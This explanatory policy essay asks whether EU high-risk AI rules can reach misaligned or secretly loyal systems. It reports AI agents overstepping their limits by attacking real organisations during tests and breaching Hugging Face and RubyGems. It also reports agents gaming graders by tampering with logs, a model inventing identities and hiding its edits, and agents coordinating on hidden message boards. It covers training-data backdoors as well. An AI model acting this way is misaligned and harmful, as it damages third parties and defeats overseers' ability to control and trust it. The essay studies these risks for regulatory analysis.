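# Misaligned and disloyal AI systems: can regulation address risks that come from design?

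## What are high-risk categories, and what are misaligned and disloyal AI systems?

In risk-based regulation, legislators sort products or activities into classes by how dangerous they are and impose stricter duties on the more dangerous classes. The European Union regulates medical devices this way, in four classes, and lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic have applied the method to artificial intelligence (AI). A high-risk category is a class of AI systems whose makers must meet testing and documentation requirements that don't apply to makers of other systems.

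Most existing high-risk categories are based on what a system is used for. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk because hiring matters to people's lives, regardless of how the software works. A misaligned system might pursue a goal that nobody gave it, and a disloyal system might secretly work for someone other than the person using it. These dangers have no obvious place in a list of risky uses, because they come from how a system is made and would be present in any use.

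### Sorting by use and sorting by design

The EU's AI Act is the most developed example of the method. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Most applications, such as spam filters, product suggestions and customer service chatbots, pose little risk and carry few duties or none. The Act also bans a short list of uses, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. The high-risk class lies between the low-risk applications and the banned uses.

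Under the EU AI Act's *Article 6*, an AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to products that EU law already requires an outside body to check before sale, when the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it. The second applies to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and policing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is a July 2026 amendment under which the Annex III rules are due to start on 2 December 2027 and the product rules on 2 August 2028.

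Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider (roughly, the company that develops and markets the system) intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For example, text-ranking software is high-risk if a firm sells it for sorting job applicants, but not if the firm sells it for sorting restaurant reviews.

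A use-based rule applies to a system because of what people use it for. Such rules in American states mostly follow the same pattern. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), describes state laws whose duties apply when an automated system makes or substantially contributes to a decision in a listed domain such as employment, housing or insurance.

Kaminski points out in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that risk regulation typically assumes people will adopt a technology despite its harms, so regulators try to fix the technology and seldom ask whether it should be used at all. Risk regulation also works best on quantifiable harms. Both points matter for systems that are dangerous by design, because their makers may not know how to fix the defect and experts may not agree on the odds of disaster.

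A design-based rule applies to a system because of how developers built it or what it is disposed to do, regardless of how anyone uses it. The clearest recent example is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill proposed by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, that has not become law. It would prohibit any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would apply whether the owner wanted the system for cancer research or for war.

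Even this bill does not quite cover misalignment, because it is based on what a system *can* do. A very capable system need not be inclined to do harm. A rule about inclinations would have to describe how a system behaves when it has the opportunity to do harm, which is much harder to specify.

There is also a reasonable case against having rules of this type at all. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation target use cases and impact instead of technical specifications. That advice seems right for harms that arise at the point of use, such as a biased hiring decision. It is less obviously right for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and have no single intended purpose, because a flaw in such a model is present wherever the model is used.

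### Misaligned systems

A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article about legal drafting, describes a small, well-known example from 2016, in which OpenAI researchers wanted to train a program to win a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. They rewarded the program for points because rewarding its place in the race was harder to implement, and they assumed that a boat collecting points would also try to finish the course. Instead, the program learned to score much higher by driving in tight circles and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, while crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire.

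The serious worry about misalignment concerns systems far more capable than one that steers a boat in circles in a video game, and its extreme form is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses this term for scenarios in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system would need certain abilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, and a propensity to use them in harmful ways, which misalignment could supply. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, which is a problem for a legal method that defines risk as probability combined with severity.

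### Disloyal systems

A disloyal system serves another party's interests against those of the person it appears to serve. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) compared AI assistants with doctors, lawyers and financial advisers. People generally assume that these professionals act in their clients' interests, and professional duties require them to. No comparable requirement applied to AI assistants, though they too were presented as working for the user's benefit. The paper called a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and puts users' interests first.

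The everyday form of disloyalty is the commercial conflict of interest. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of "Alexa for Shopping", an agent that Amazon launched in May 2026. It uses a customer's shopping history and preferences to recommend products and purchases. Amazon also sells products and has advertising partners, so it stands to gain if the agent favors its own or its partners' products. It does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. Genasci Smith and colleagues object that Amazon has this incentive and customers cannot check whether it affects the recommendations, but they do not show that it does.

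A secret loyalty is more deliberate. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is about models that advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party. The paper calls this actor the principal, a general term for the person or body on whose behalf a system acts. An ordinary assistant's principal is supposed to be its user, but a secretly loyal assistant has another principal whom the user does not know about.

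Such loyalties could vary a good deal. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a post that accompanied the paper, distinguishes a model that acts only on a narrow trigger, such as a password, from one that examines every conversation for an opportunity. It also distinguishes a model that performs one fixed action, such as inserting a particular security hole into software, from one that uses its own judgment about what would help its principal most.

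To a user, misalignment and a secret loyalty might look the same, because in both cases the system is working toward something the user never asked for. They differ in how they came about. Nobody wanted the boat to go in circles, whereas a secretly loyal model does what somebody wanted and is very well aligned with whoever planted the loyalty. This difference matters a great deal to a legislator, because planting a loyalty is an act that a law can forbid and punish. A misaligned system may have no culprit, so a law would have to apply to the system itself or to how careful its developer was.

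Some real cases are harder to classify. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* requires that someone intentionally caused the loyalty, so on xAI's account Grok 4 did not have one. Grok 4 comes closer to fitting the looser definition in the abstract of the conference paper, which requires that the model advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure but does not mention intent. Since the same researchers have defined the term both ways, a statute would have to specify which definition it uses. Requiring proof of intent would make the offence clearer, but it would exclude many systems that are just as bad for their users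 even though nobody intended the behaviour.

### Proxy terms

A law's real object, such as safety, tends to be hard to observe, so drafters usually rely on a proxy term, an easily checked feature that stands in for that object. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* illustrates the difficulty of using proxy terms with an imaginary rule from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, "no vehicles in the park". A car is clearly a vehicle, but whether a bicycle or a toy car counts is debatable, and later inventions such as drones make the rule even harder to apply.

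A rule is overinclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose and underinclusive when it misses cases within it. If the only purpose of Hart's rule is to keep diesel fumes away from visitors, the rule is overinclusive, because it bans many vehicles that emit none. If the purpose is instead to stop loud music, the rule is underinclusive, because anyone can carry a loudspeaker in on foot.

Proxies can still be worth using. The article borrows an example from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer, who compared a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with an instruction to "drive safely". Some people drive safely at 60 and some drive dangerously at 40, so the limit prohibits some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving. But it is much easier to obey and enforce than the instruction, which can justify those errors.

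An AI system's intended purpose is a proxy of this sort for the harm the system might do. It is easy to check because the provider has to write it down. It is underinclusive where the danger has little to do with the stated purpose, as with a misaligned general-purpose assistant that its provider markets for drafting emails. Design-based rules need proxies too. Legislators already use one, the compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which a law's duties apply. Computation can be counted, unlike dangerous dispositions, but a threshold may cover a harmless large model and miss a small one with a secret loyalty.

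### Where the proposal came from

The suggestion that European AI law should take account of loyalty dates from 2020, before the AI Act had been drafted. In February of that year, the European Commission published a white paper proposing mandatory requirements for high-risk applications. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US-based non-profit that Anthony Aguirre co-founded, responded with ten recommendations in its *Additional Comments on the "White Paper"*.

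FLI advised the Commission to focus primarily on the specific use of a system, but warned that a reckless or unsafe system could endanger safety and fundamental rights in any sector. It wanted regulators to consider disloyalty as an immaterial harm, alongside loss of privacy and discrimination, in conformity assessments, the process of showing that high-risk systems meet the legal requirements. This would have added a loyalty check for systems that were already high-risk, without changing which systems counted as high-risk.

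FLI's example was a personalised education system. A student assumes that it recommends whatever will best help her learn, but its producer has paying sponsors, and the system is designed to steer her towards certain opinions about, say, the health effects of smokeless nicotine products or the economic effects of lower taxes. She is worse off because the system has deceived her, and FLI thought society would also be worse off if enough people's views were skewed this way.

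FLI asked for mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest more generally. Its example was a mapping service whose users expect the shortest or fastest route, but whose algorithm slightly favors routes past a certain type of business, where some drivers stop and buy a meal. FLI accepted that a free service may need to earn money, and asked only that the producer tell people about the weighting. It reasoned that producers could do so because a financial incentive usually lies behind such conflicts and they will "undoubtedly be aware" of them. This reasoning is convincing for the mapping service, but it doesn't apply to a secret loyalty, which someone has deliberately hidden, or to misalignment, which the producer may not know about. FLI also recommended that a company replacing a human adviser with AI keep the adviser's legal duties to the client, an idea close to later theories of fiduciary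 duty.

The submission discusses misalignment elsewhere, under risk tiers. The white paper divided applications into high-risk and everything else, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) objected that companies would lobby to keep the high-risk class small and then argue that their own products fell outside it. FLI pointed to a five-level scheme from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which ranged from no special measures to a complete or partial ban. It wrote that as AI advanced, a lack of human control and of predictable alignment with goals might come to require the strictest measures. This is one conditional sentence in a fifteen-page document, and it does not explain how to identify a system with these problems.

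The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* appeared in August 2021. Its first main recommendation was to account for the full and future risks of AI, according to the reading note *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*. A year later, the institute proposed changes on general-purpose systems (Future of Life Institute, 2022).

### What "hypothetical" can mean

FLI knew that it was asking for rules about systems that were rare or did not yet exist. In 2020 it conceded that systems that continue learning after sale were "not particularly common", but it thought it would be negligent to revise the law without addressing them. The natural objection is that legislators have enough to do without regulating hypothetical systems. The strength of that objection depends on what "hypothetical" means, and people use the word for at least three situations.

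"Hypothetical" sometimes means that nobody has built the system being discussed. An AI system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, is hypothetical in this sense. The evidence about it consists of arguments and extrapolation from weaker systems.

In other cases, a system exists but has shown the worrying behaviour only in tests, as with secret loyalties. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a 2026 experiment in which Lamerton and Roger further trained existing Qwen-2.5 models to favour a chosen principal under specific conditions. The experiment showed that a narrow secret loyalty is possible, but not whether any model on the market has one. Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because some models show evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

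Finally, a system may show the behaviour in daily use without any documented harm. In *Corporate Loyalty*, for example, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, asked for open-ended discussion using 25 prompts, and scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such tendency.

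The effect was modest. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean a model that is always favourable about its own maker and always unfavourable about other makers, although Finke and Casper note that no usable model could get near 1. They could not say whether the bias was deliberate, accidental or a form of misalignment. They also did not measure whether it harmed readers, who would have had trouble noticing it because it shows up only in statistics over many answers.

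## How much of the risk is still hypothetical?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute were running for their own purposes attacked the computers of outside organisations. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction. Nobody had told these agents to attack outsiders, so milder forms of misalignment are no longer hypothetical. The evidence for disloyalty is much weaker.

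### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

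In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers who approve the project's changes and invented several online identities to press one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

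AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. Nobody told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI could not say for certain when Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. In October, it returned to this question in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

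### The breach of Hugging Face

The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet connection, and OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses in its public products.

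OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck found a way onto the internet through a shared software service, which they also used as a message board. They then searched other companies' systems for material that might help with their tasks. About 1,200 agents took part over a week, according to Greenblatt's summary of an outside investigation (2026).

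Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but some had read online that the grading program would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days in the hope of passing that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include this check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others refused to join in.

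The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to the police. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

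OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said it should never have happened. It put much of the blame on reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to earn a reward, and illustrated this with a boat-racing game that researchers have used as an example since 2016. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), also investigated for six days at OpenAI's premises and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety research group. They found that the agents had also tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring program would accept their cheating.

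### RubyGems

An earlier case came to light only in September. RubyGems is the service programmers use to share packages of Ruby code. On 11 and 12 May, unknown accounts submitted more than 2,000 packages to it, and the maintainers stopped new sign-ups for four days. Security companies were puzzled because the packages were collecting publicly available information from British local government websites.

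Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, concluded that the accounts behind the attack belonged to OpenAI's internal agents, which were looking things up on the web. The agents had used a documentation site for Ruby packages to run their own code. They had also tried to steal users' API keys, the passwords that programs use, through a previously unreported flaw. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the theft succeeded. They could study the packages but not the agents' reasoning, so they could not say why the agents chose this method.

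Their case for blaming OpenAI was circumstantial but fairly strong. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and one gave a contact address beginning with "openai". Willison (2026), in a blog post that shares their title, was more persuaded by the kind of files the agents were looking for, which resembled those sought by another group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own.

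Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI confirmed its agents were involved and described their tasks as benign. RubyGems said it could not tell who had written the packages. A day later, Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, still described OpenAI as investigating. Willison was troubled that OpenAI had apparently not told RubyGems earlier. He reasoned that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records or had found it and kept quiet.

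If the tasks were benign, the case is more worrying as evidence of misalignment than one where an agent attacks the wrong target during a hacking exercise. These agents were asked only to find some public documents, not to attack anything.

### The sceptical reading

Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, reported that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off powerful new products. The order of events makes this unlikely. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Outsiders traced the RubyGems packages four months after the sign-ups closed.

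The test conditions are a better reason for doubt, because both July incidents happened during hacking exercises with safeguards off. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could reduce its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Ordinary customers therefore probably face much less risk than the incidents suggest.

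This is less reassuring about the models themselves, because a model whose conduct depends so heavily on its surroundings may misbehave again when those surroundings change, and developers do change them. For example, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited customers for defensive security work without the safety classifiers it builds into the more widely available Fable 5.

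The trouble at OpenAI began on 8 May with a spreadsheet task rather than a hacking exercise. An agent could not open some linked files, so it tried to compromise the shared software service to reach the internet. The attempt failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note on the service asking other agents for the file. That note started the first message board. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents on a web-research task that exchanged thousands of messages by editing public wikis.

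Operator error is another possible explanation, and Anthropic initially favoured something like it for three incidents of its own. In each, a Claude model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records.

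In July Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. It later tested that explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

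Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. The company still believes that nothing would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated from the internet. These explanations can both be true, because operator error gave the models access to real targets and misalignment accounts for what they did with that access.

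Such incidents are also becoming harder to blame on any one operator's practices. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists a similar case from August 2026, in which a Meta model reportedly exploited a flaw in a real service during a security test.

Sceptics have a stronger case about the amount of harm. An automated label in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classes the breach as direct harm to property, though the OECD does not present such labels as its official view. Hugging Face faced a week of high costs, RubyGems turned away new users for four days, and a company lost some records. These harms are real, but ordinary criminals regularly cause similar ones. The AISI case might have been worse if the maintainer had been less careful. AISI thought that only human vigilance had kept several of the attempts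 from succeeding.

### How far this is from loss of control

None of these agents seems to have had a long-term aim of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents, and in three of the four cases it has now disclosed, a single run was responsible. The OpenAI agents are slightly more worrying. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for what they called the "swarm". When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

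Even so, OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, which is the main difference between this episode and loss of control. But understanding took some time. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June another alert led responders to the board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. The alert that exposed the breach came on 19 July, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face had ended.

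Some early evidence about longer-term aims comes from training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasons without being prompted about how its actions during training will affect future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, so this is not an example of a misaligned goal. Apollo is concerned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them. Such a model might behave well in training so that its developers would leave it unchanged.

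That possibility is still hypothetical because researchers have seen the reasoning without the harmful goal. An AI system that could evade its developers indefinitely is more hypothetical, since nobody is known to have built one. The incidents make both somewhat more plausible, because they show agents deceiving people and getting around technical barriers without being told to. But they did not test the extreme case, and a legislator who cites them as proof of it would be overstating the evidence.

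### Commercial disloyalty

The incentive for commercial disloyalty is much better documented than the harm, as with Amazon's shopping agent. Finke and Casper measured a real bias, but a model favouring its own maker when discussing the news is quite different from one steering a customer towards a sponsor.

Harm of this kind is also hard to record. Hugging Face could consult its logs after its servers were broken into, but a shopper who pays a little too much for a kettle has no such record and would need to know what an impartial assistant would have recommended. The company that runs the assistant is in the best position to make that comparison but has little reason to publish the result.

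A researcher could make the comparison from outside by giving an assistant the same request many times, with and without a sponsor among the options, and checking whether its recommendations shifted towards the sponsor when the sponsor's product was worse or more expensive. Such a shift would establish steering but not harm, because users may ignore bad recommendations. A law that depends on documented harm to consumers would therefore need evidence that is difficult to collect, whether or not steering is common.

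### Secret loyalties

The closest thing to a real secret loyalty came from one person's attempt to show that a model's training data could be poisoned. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text created a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets someone change how a model behaves, and users could then bypass R1's safety restrictions. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) bases its description of the case on an account that Pliny co-wrote.

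The case is important because Pliny apparently needed no access to DeepSeek's own systems. But a backdoor is only part of a secret loyalty. This one made R1 easier to misuse but did not make it work for Pliny, and Banerjee and Aarne do not report any resulting harm.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish simple backdoors, which they consider feasible already, from sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model would look for ways to help whoever it secretly serves without waiting for a trigger. They think current models lack the "situational awareness, intelligence, and agency" to scheme in this way, though they expect this may change soon. As evidence that simple backdoors are feasible, they cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one. The number needed hardly varied with the size of the model, but the largest model tested had 13 billion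 parameters (the values adjusted during training), and leading models are generally thought to be far larger.

Their judgment about sophisticated loyalties looks less secure after the summer's incidents. Mythos 5 invented people and hid what it had done, and OpenAI's agents divided up work and pursued a plan for days. A scheming model would need these abilities, among others. But the agents were poor at keeping secrets. They wrote down their intentions in reasoning that their developers could read, and some put an abbreviation of their maker's name on the packages they used in an attack. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would have to hide it throughout testing and then through months of use by people with every reason to look for it.

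The lack of documented cases of secret loyalty does not show that there are none. In the RubyGems episode, it took four months to identify agents that had left obvious clues to their identity. Anthropic found one of its incidents, from January 2026, only in August, after its first search had missed it. A loyalty that someone had deliberately concealed would be harder to find than either. But if nobody can detect secret loyalties, a legislator can learn very little from the lack of cases, and it certainly gives no reason to think that such loyalties exist.

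### What is left of "no documented harms"

Misalignment has now caused documented harm, if harm includes break-ins, lost records and interrupted services. There is still no documented harm from loss of control or, as far as AISI could tell, from attacks of this kind by models in ordinary use. The finding about ordinary use matters because most people encounter AI systems as customers, not as accidental targets of a test.

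Some AI products already on the market give commercially biased answers, but the harm from this kind of disloyalty is still hypothetical. For secret loyalties, both the behaviour and the harm are still hypothetical, judging by the public evidence.

| | Not known to exist | Seen only in training or experiments | Seen outside the laboratory, no harm recorded | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
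| **Misalignment** | A system that people can no longer stop | GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training | Mythos 5's attempt on an open-source project (AISI) | The Hugging Face breach; the RubyGems closure; the attacks disclosed by Anthropic |
| **Commercial disloyalty** | | | Models' bias towards their own makers (Finke and Casper) | None measured |
| **Secret loyalty** | A model that schemes for a hidden principal without a trigger | Narrow loyalties planted in Qwen-2.5 models | The DeepSeek R1 backdoor, which served no principal (Banerjee and Aarne) | None known |

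## Can the EU's list of high-risk uses take in a misaligned system?

The AI Act's high-risk rules can apply to a misaligned system, but only because of what it is used for. They cover a system that screens job applicants whether or not it is misaligned. The European Commission can add uses to the list in Annex III without new legislation, but the conditions on that power would stop it from adding misalignment itself.

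A hypothetical office-scheduling agent reads employees' calendars, books rooms and sends invitations. During training, it completed more tasks when it had access to more accounts, and it came to seek access even when no task required it. Testers corrected this habit whenever they noticed it, so the agent learned to hide it, and its developers believe that the agent only arranges meetings.

### Classifying the scheduling agent

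The agent counts as an AI system under the Act, whose definition covers systems that work towards "explicit or implicit objectives". A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) states that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, but classification as high-risk depends on the intended purpose.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers should describe a system's functions and uses without ambiguity. The scheduling agent's provider could do this in good faith and still leave out the hidden goal, because it does not know the goal exists. A provider that had planted a secret loyalty would leave it out deliberately. The Act also refers to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but this means use outside the intended purpose, whereas the agent collects access to accounts while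 its users follow the manual.

The product route into the high-risk class covers safety components of products regulated by the laws in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The European Union's July 2026 amendment narrowed this route by excluding systems used solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The exception for dangerous failures is the closest this part of the Act comes to a design-based rule, because it depends on what happens when a system goes wrong. If a manufacturer put the agent in charge of a lift, the agent would probably be high-risk. When the agent runs in an office calendar, it is not part of any product this route covers. Building it into a wireless display for meeting-room doors would not bring it under the route, which excludes products that need outside checks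 only for their radio equipment.

A system can also be high-risk under Annex III. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. To qualify, a system must match a specific use listed under one of these areas. The employment uses include recruitment, decisions about promotion and dismissal, and allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. The scheduling agent finds free hours for meetings and does none of these things, so it is not high-risk. An agent that gave the worst shifts to the employees least likely to complain would match the last use.

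The answer could change if the provider sold the agent as an assistant for any kind of office work. The European Commission proposes that a system's intended purpose should include high-risk uses when the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. The system would then be high-risk, particularly if it was capable of those uses and the provider could reasonably foresee them. Terms of service that forbid using the agent for recruitment would not be enough to exclude that use if the company's advertising showed the agent sorting CVs.

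This reading could bring many general-purpose assistants into the high-risk class, including misaligned ones, before anyone used them for something sensitive. But broad marketing is a poor proxy for misalignment. A provider could take its agent out of the class by clearly limiting the agent's uses in all its materials, without changing the agent's goals. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models don't depend on this classification.

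The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### The same agent in recruitment

Now suppose an employer uses the agent to read job applications and rank the candidates. Annex III lists the analysis and filtering of job applications, so the agent becomes high-risk, even though its code and hidden goal are unchanged. A provider that sells the agent for recruitment has the legal duties. If the employer is the one who changes the agent's intended purpose, the employer may take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

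In that case, the original provider must help the employer, for example by giving it technical access for testing and telling it about known limitations and failure modes. Even a cooperative provider can disclose only the failures it knows about. The July 2026 amendment releases the provider from this duty to help if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. An employer could therefore become responsible for a system that it did not build and has no right under this provision to inspect.

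The agent might still escape through the exemptions in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act. These apply to systems that pose no significant risk of harm because they are intended for limited work:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving something a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human review; or
- preparing for an assessment.

No system that profiles people can use these exemptions. The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system.

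An agent that ranks candidates is unlikely to be exempt. The European Commission gives the example of a recruitment system whose recommendations affect which candidates reach employers, and concludes that it would not qualify. An agent that only books interviews is more likely to qualify. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the draft guidelines allow exemptions for genuinely separable components that do strictly procedural or preparatory work. But the exemption depends on what the provider *intends* the agent to do. An agent that quietly offered some candidates the worst interview times could affect who got the job, even though its provider had claimed the exemption in good faith.

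None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the product rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A recruitment agent put on the market before 2 December 2027 will be exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, although providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies update AI agents often, so the exemption may be short for many products. But discovering a hidden goal in an agent would not end the exemption, because the agent's design would not have changed.

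### What the duties would reach

The European Union says the high-risk requirements address risks that include "unpredictable model behaviour", so they have some relevance to misalignment. Three of the requirements relate to the recruitment agent's hidden goal.

The risk management duty in Article 9 comes closest to covering misalignment. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks that arise when people use the agent as intended, and a misaligned agent may do its damage during such use. After the incidents of 2026, a provider would struggle to argue that it could not foresee an agent acquiring access it was not given. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider could argue that the duty does not extend to hidden goals because nobody yet knows how to remove them reliably. The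 provider must also test the agent against measures suited to its intended purpose, but an agent that ranks candidates accurately would do well on a test of ranking even if it had hidden goals.

Article 14 requires the agent to be designed so that people can monitor it, notice anomalies and stop it. This would help if a recruiter saw the agent opening mailboxes it had no reason to read. But the recruiter is more likely to be looking at the shortlist, and the agent has learned to hide what it does elsewhere. Being able to stop the agent would help against loss of control only as long as the agent did not interfere with attempts to stop it.

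Article 15's robustness and cybersecurity requirements deal more with faults and attacks. They include protection against people who poison training data, so they are quite directly relevant to a secret loyalty planted by an outsider. They are less suited to a goal that the agent acquired in ordinary training, because an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal is not malfunctioning in the usual sense and might score very well on robustness. If the provider planted the loyalty itself, there would be no outside attacker to guard against.

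The provider of a recruitment system checks its own compliance before sale. Among the Annex III uses, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems. High-risk status would therefore make the agent's provider look for problems and record the search. This has some value, but it would not require an independent search for hidden goals.

### Trying to add misaligned systems to Annex III

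The Commission could try to add "AI systems that pursue goals their providers did not intend" to the list under Article 7, which lets it add or modify uses by delegated act. The Commission adopts such an act itself, and the act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for longer. A new entry must meet two conditions. The systems must be intended for use in one of the eight existing areas, and they must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from systems already on the list.

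Adding misaligned systems to the list fails the first condition, because misalignment isn't a use and misaligned systems aren't intended for any particular area. The Commission could narrow the entry to misaligned systems intended for recruitment, but Annex III already covers recruitment systems whether or not they are misaligned, so this would add very little.

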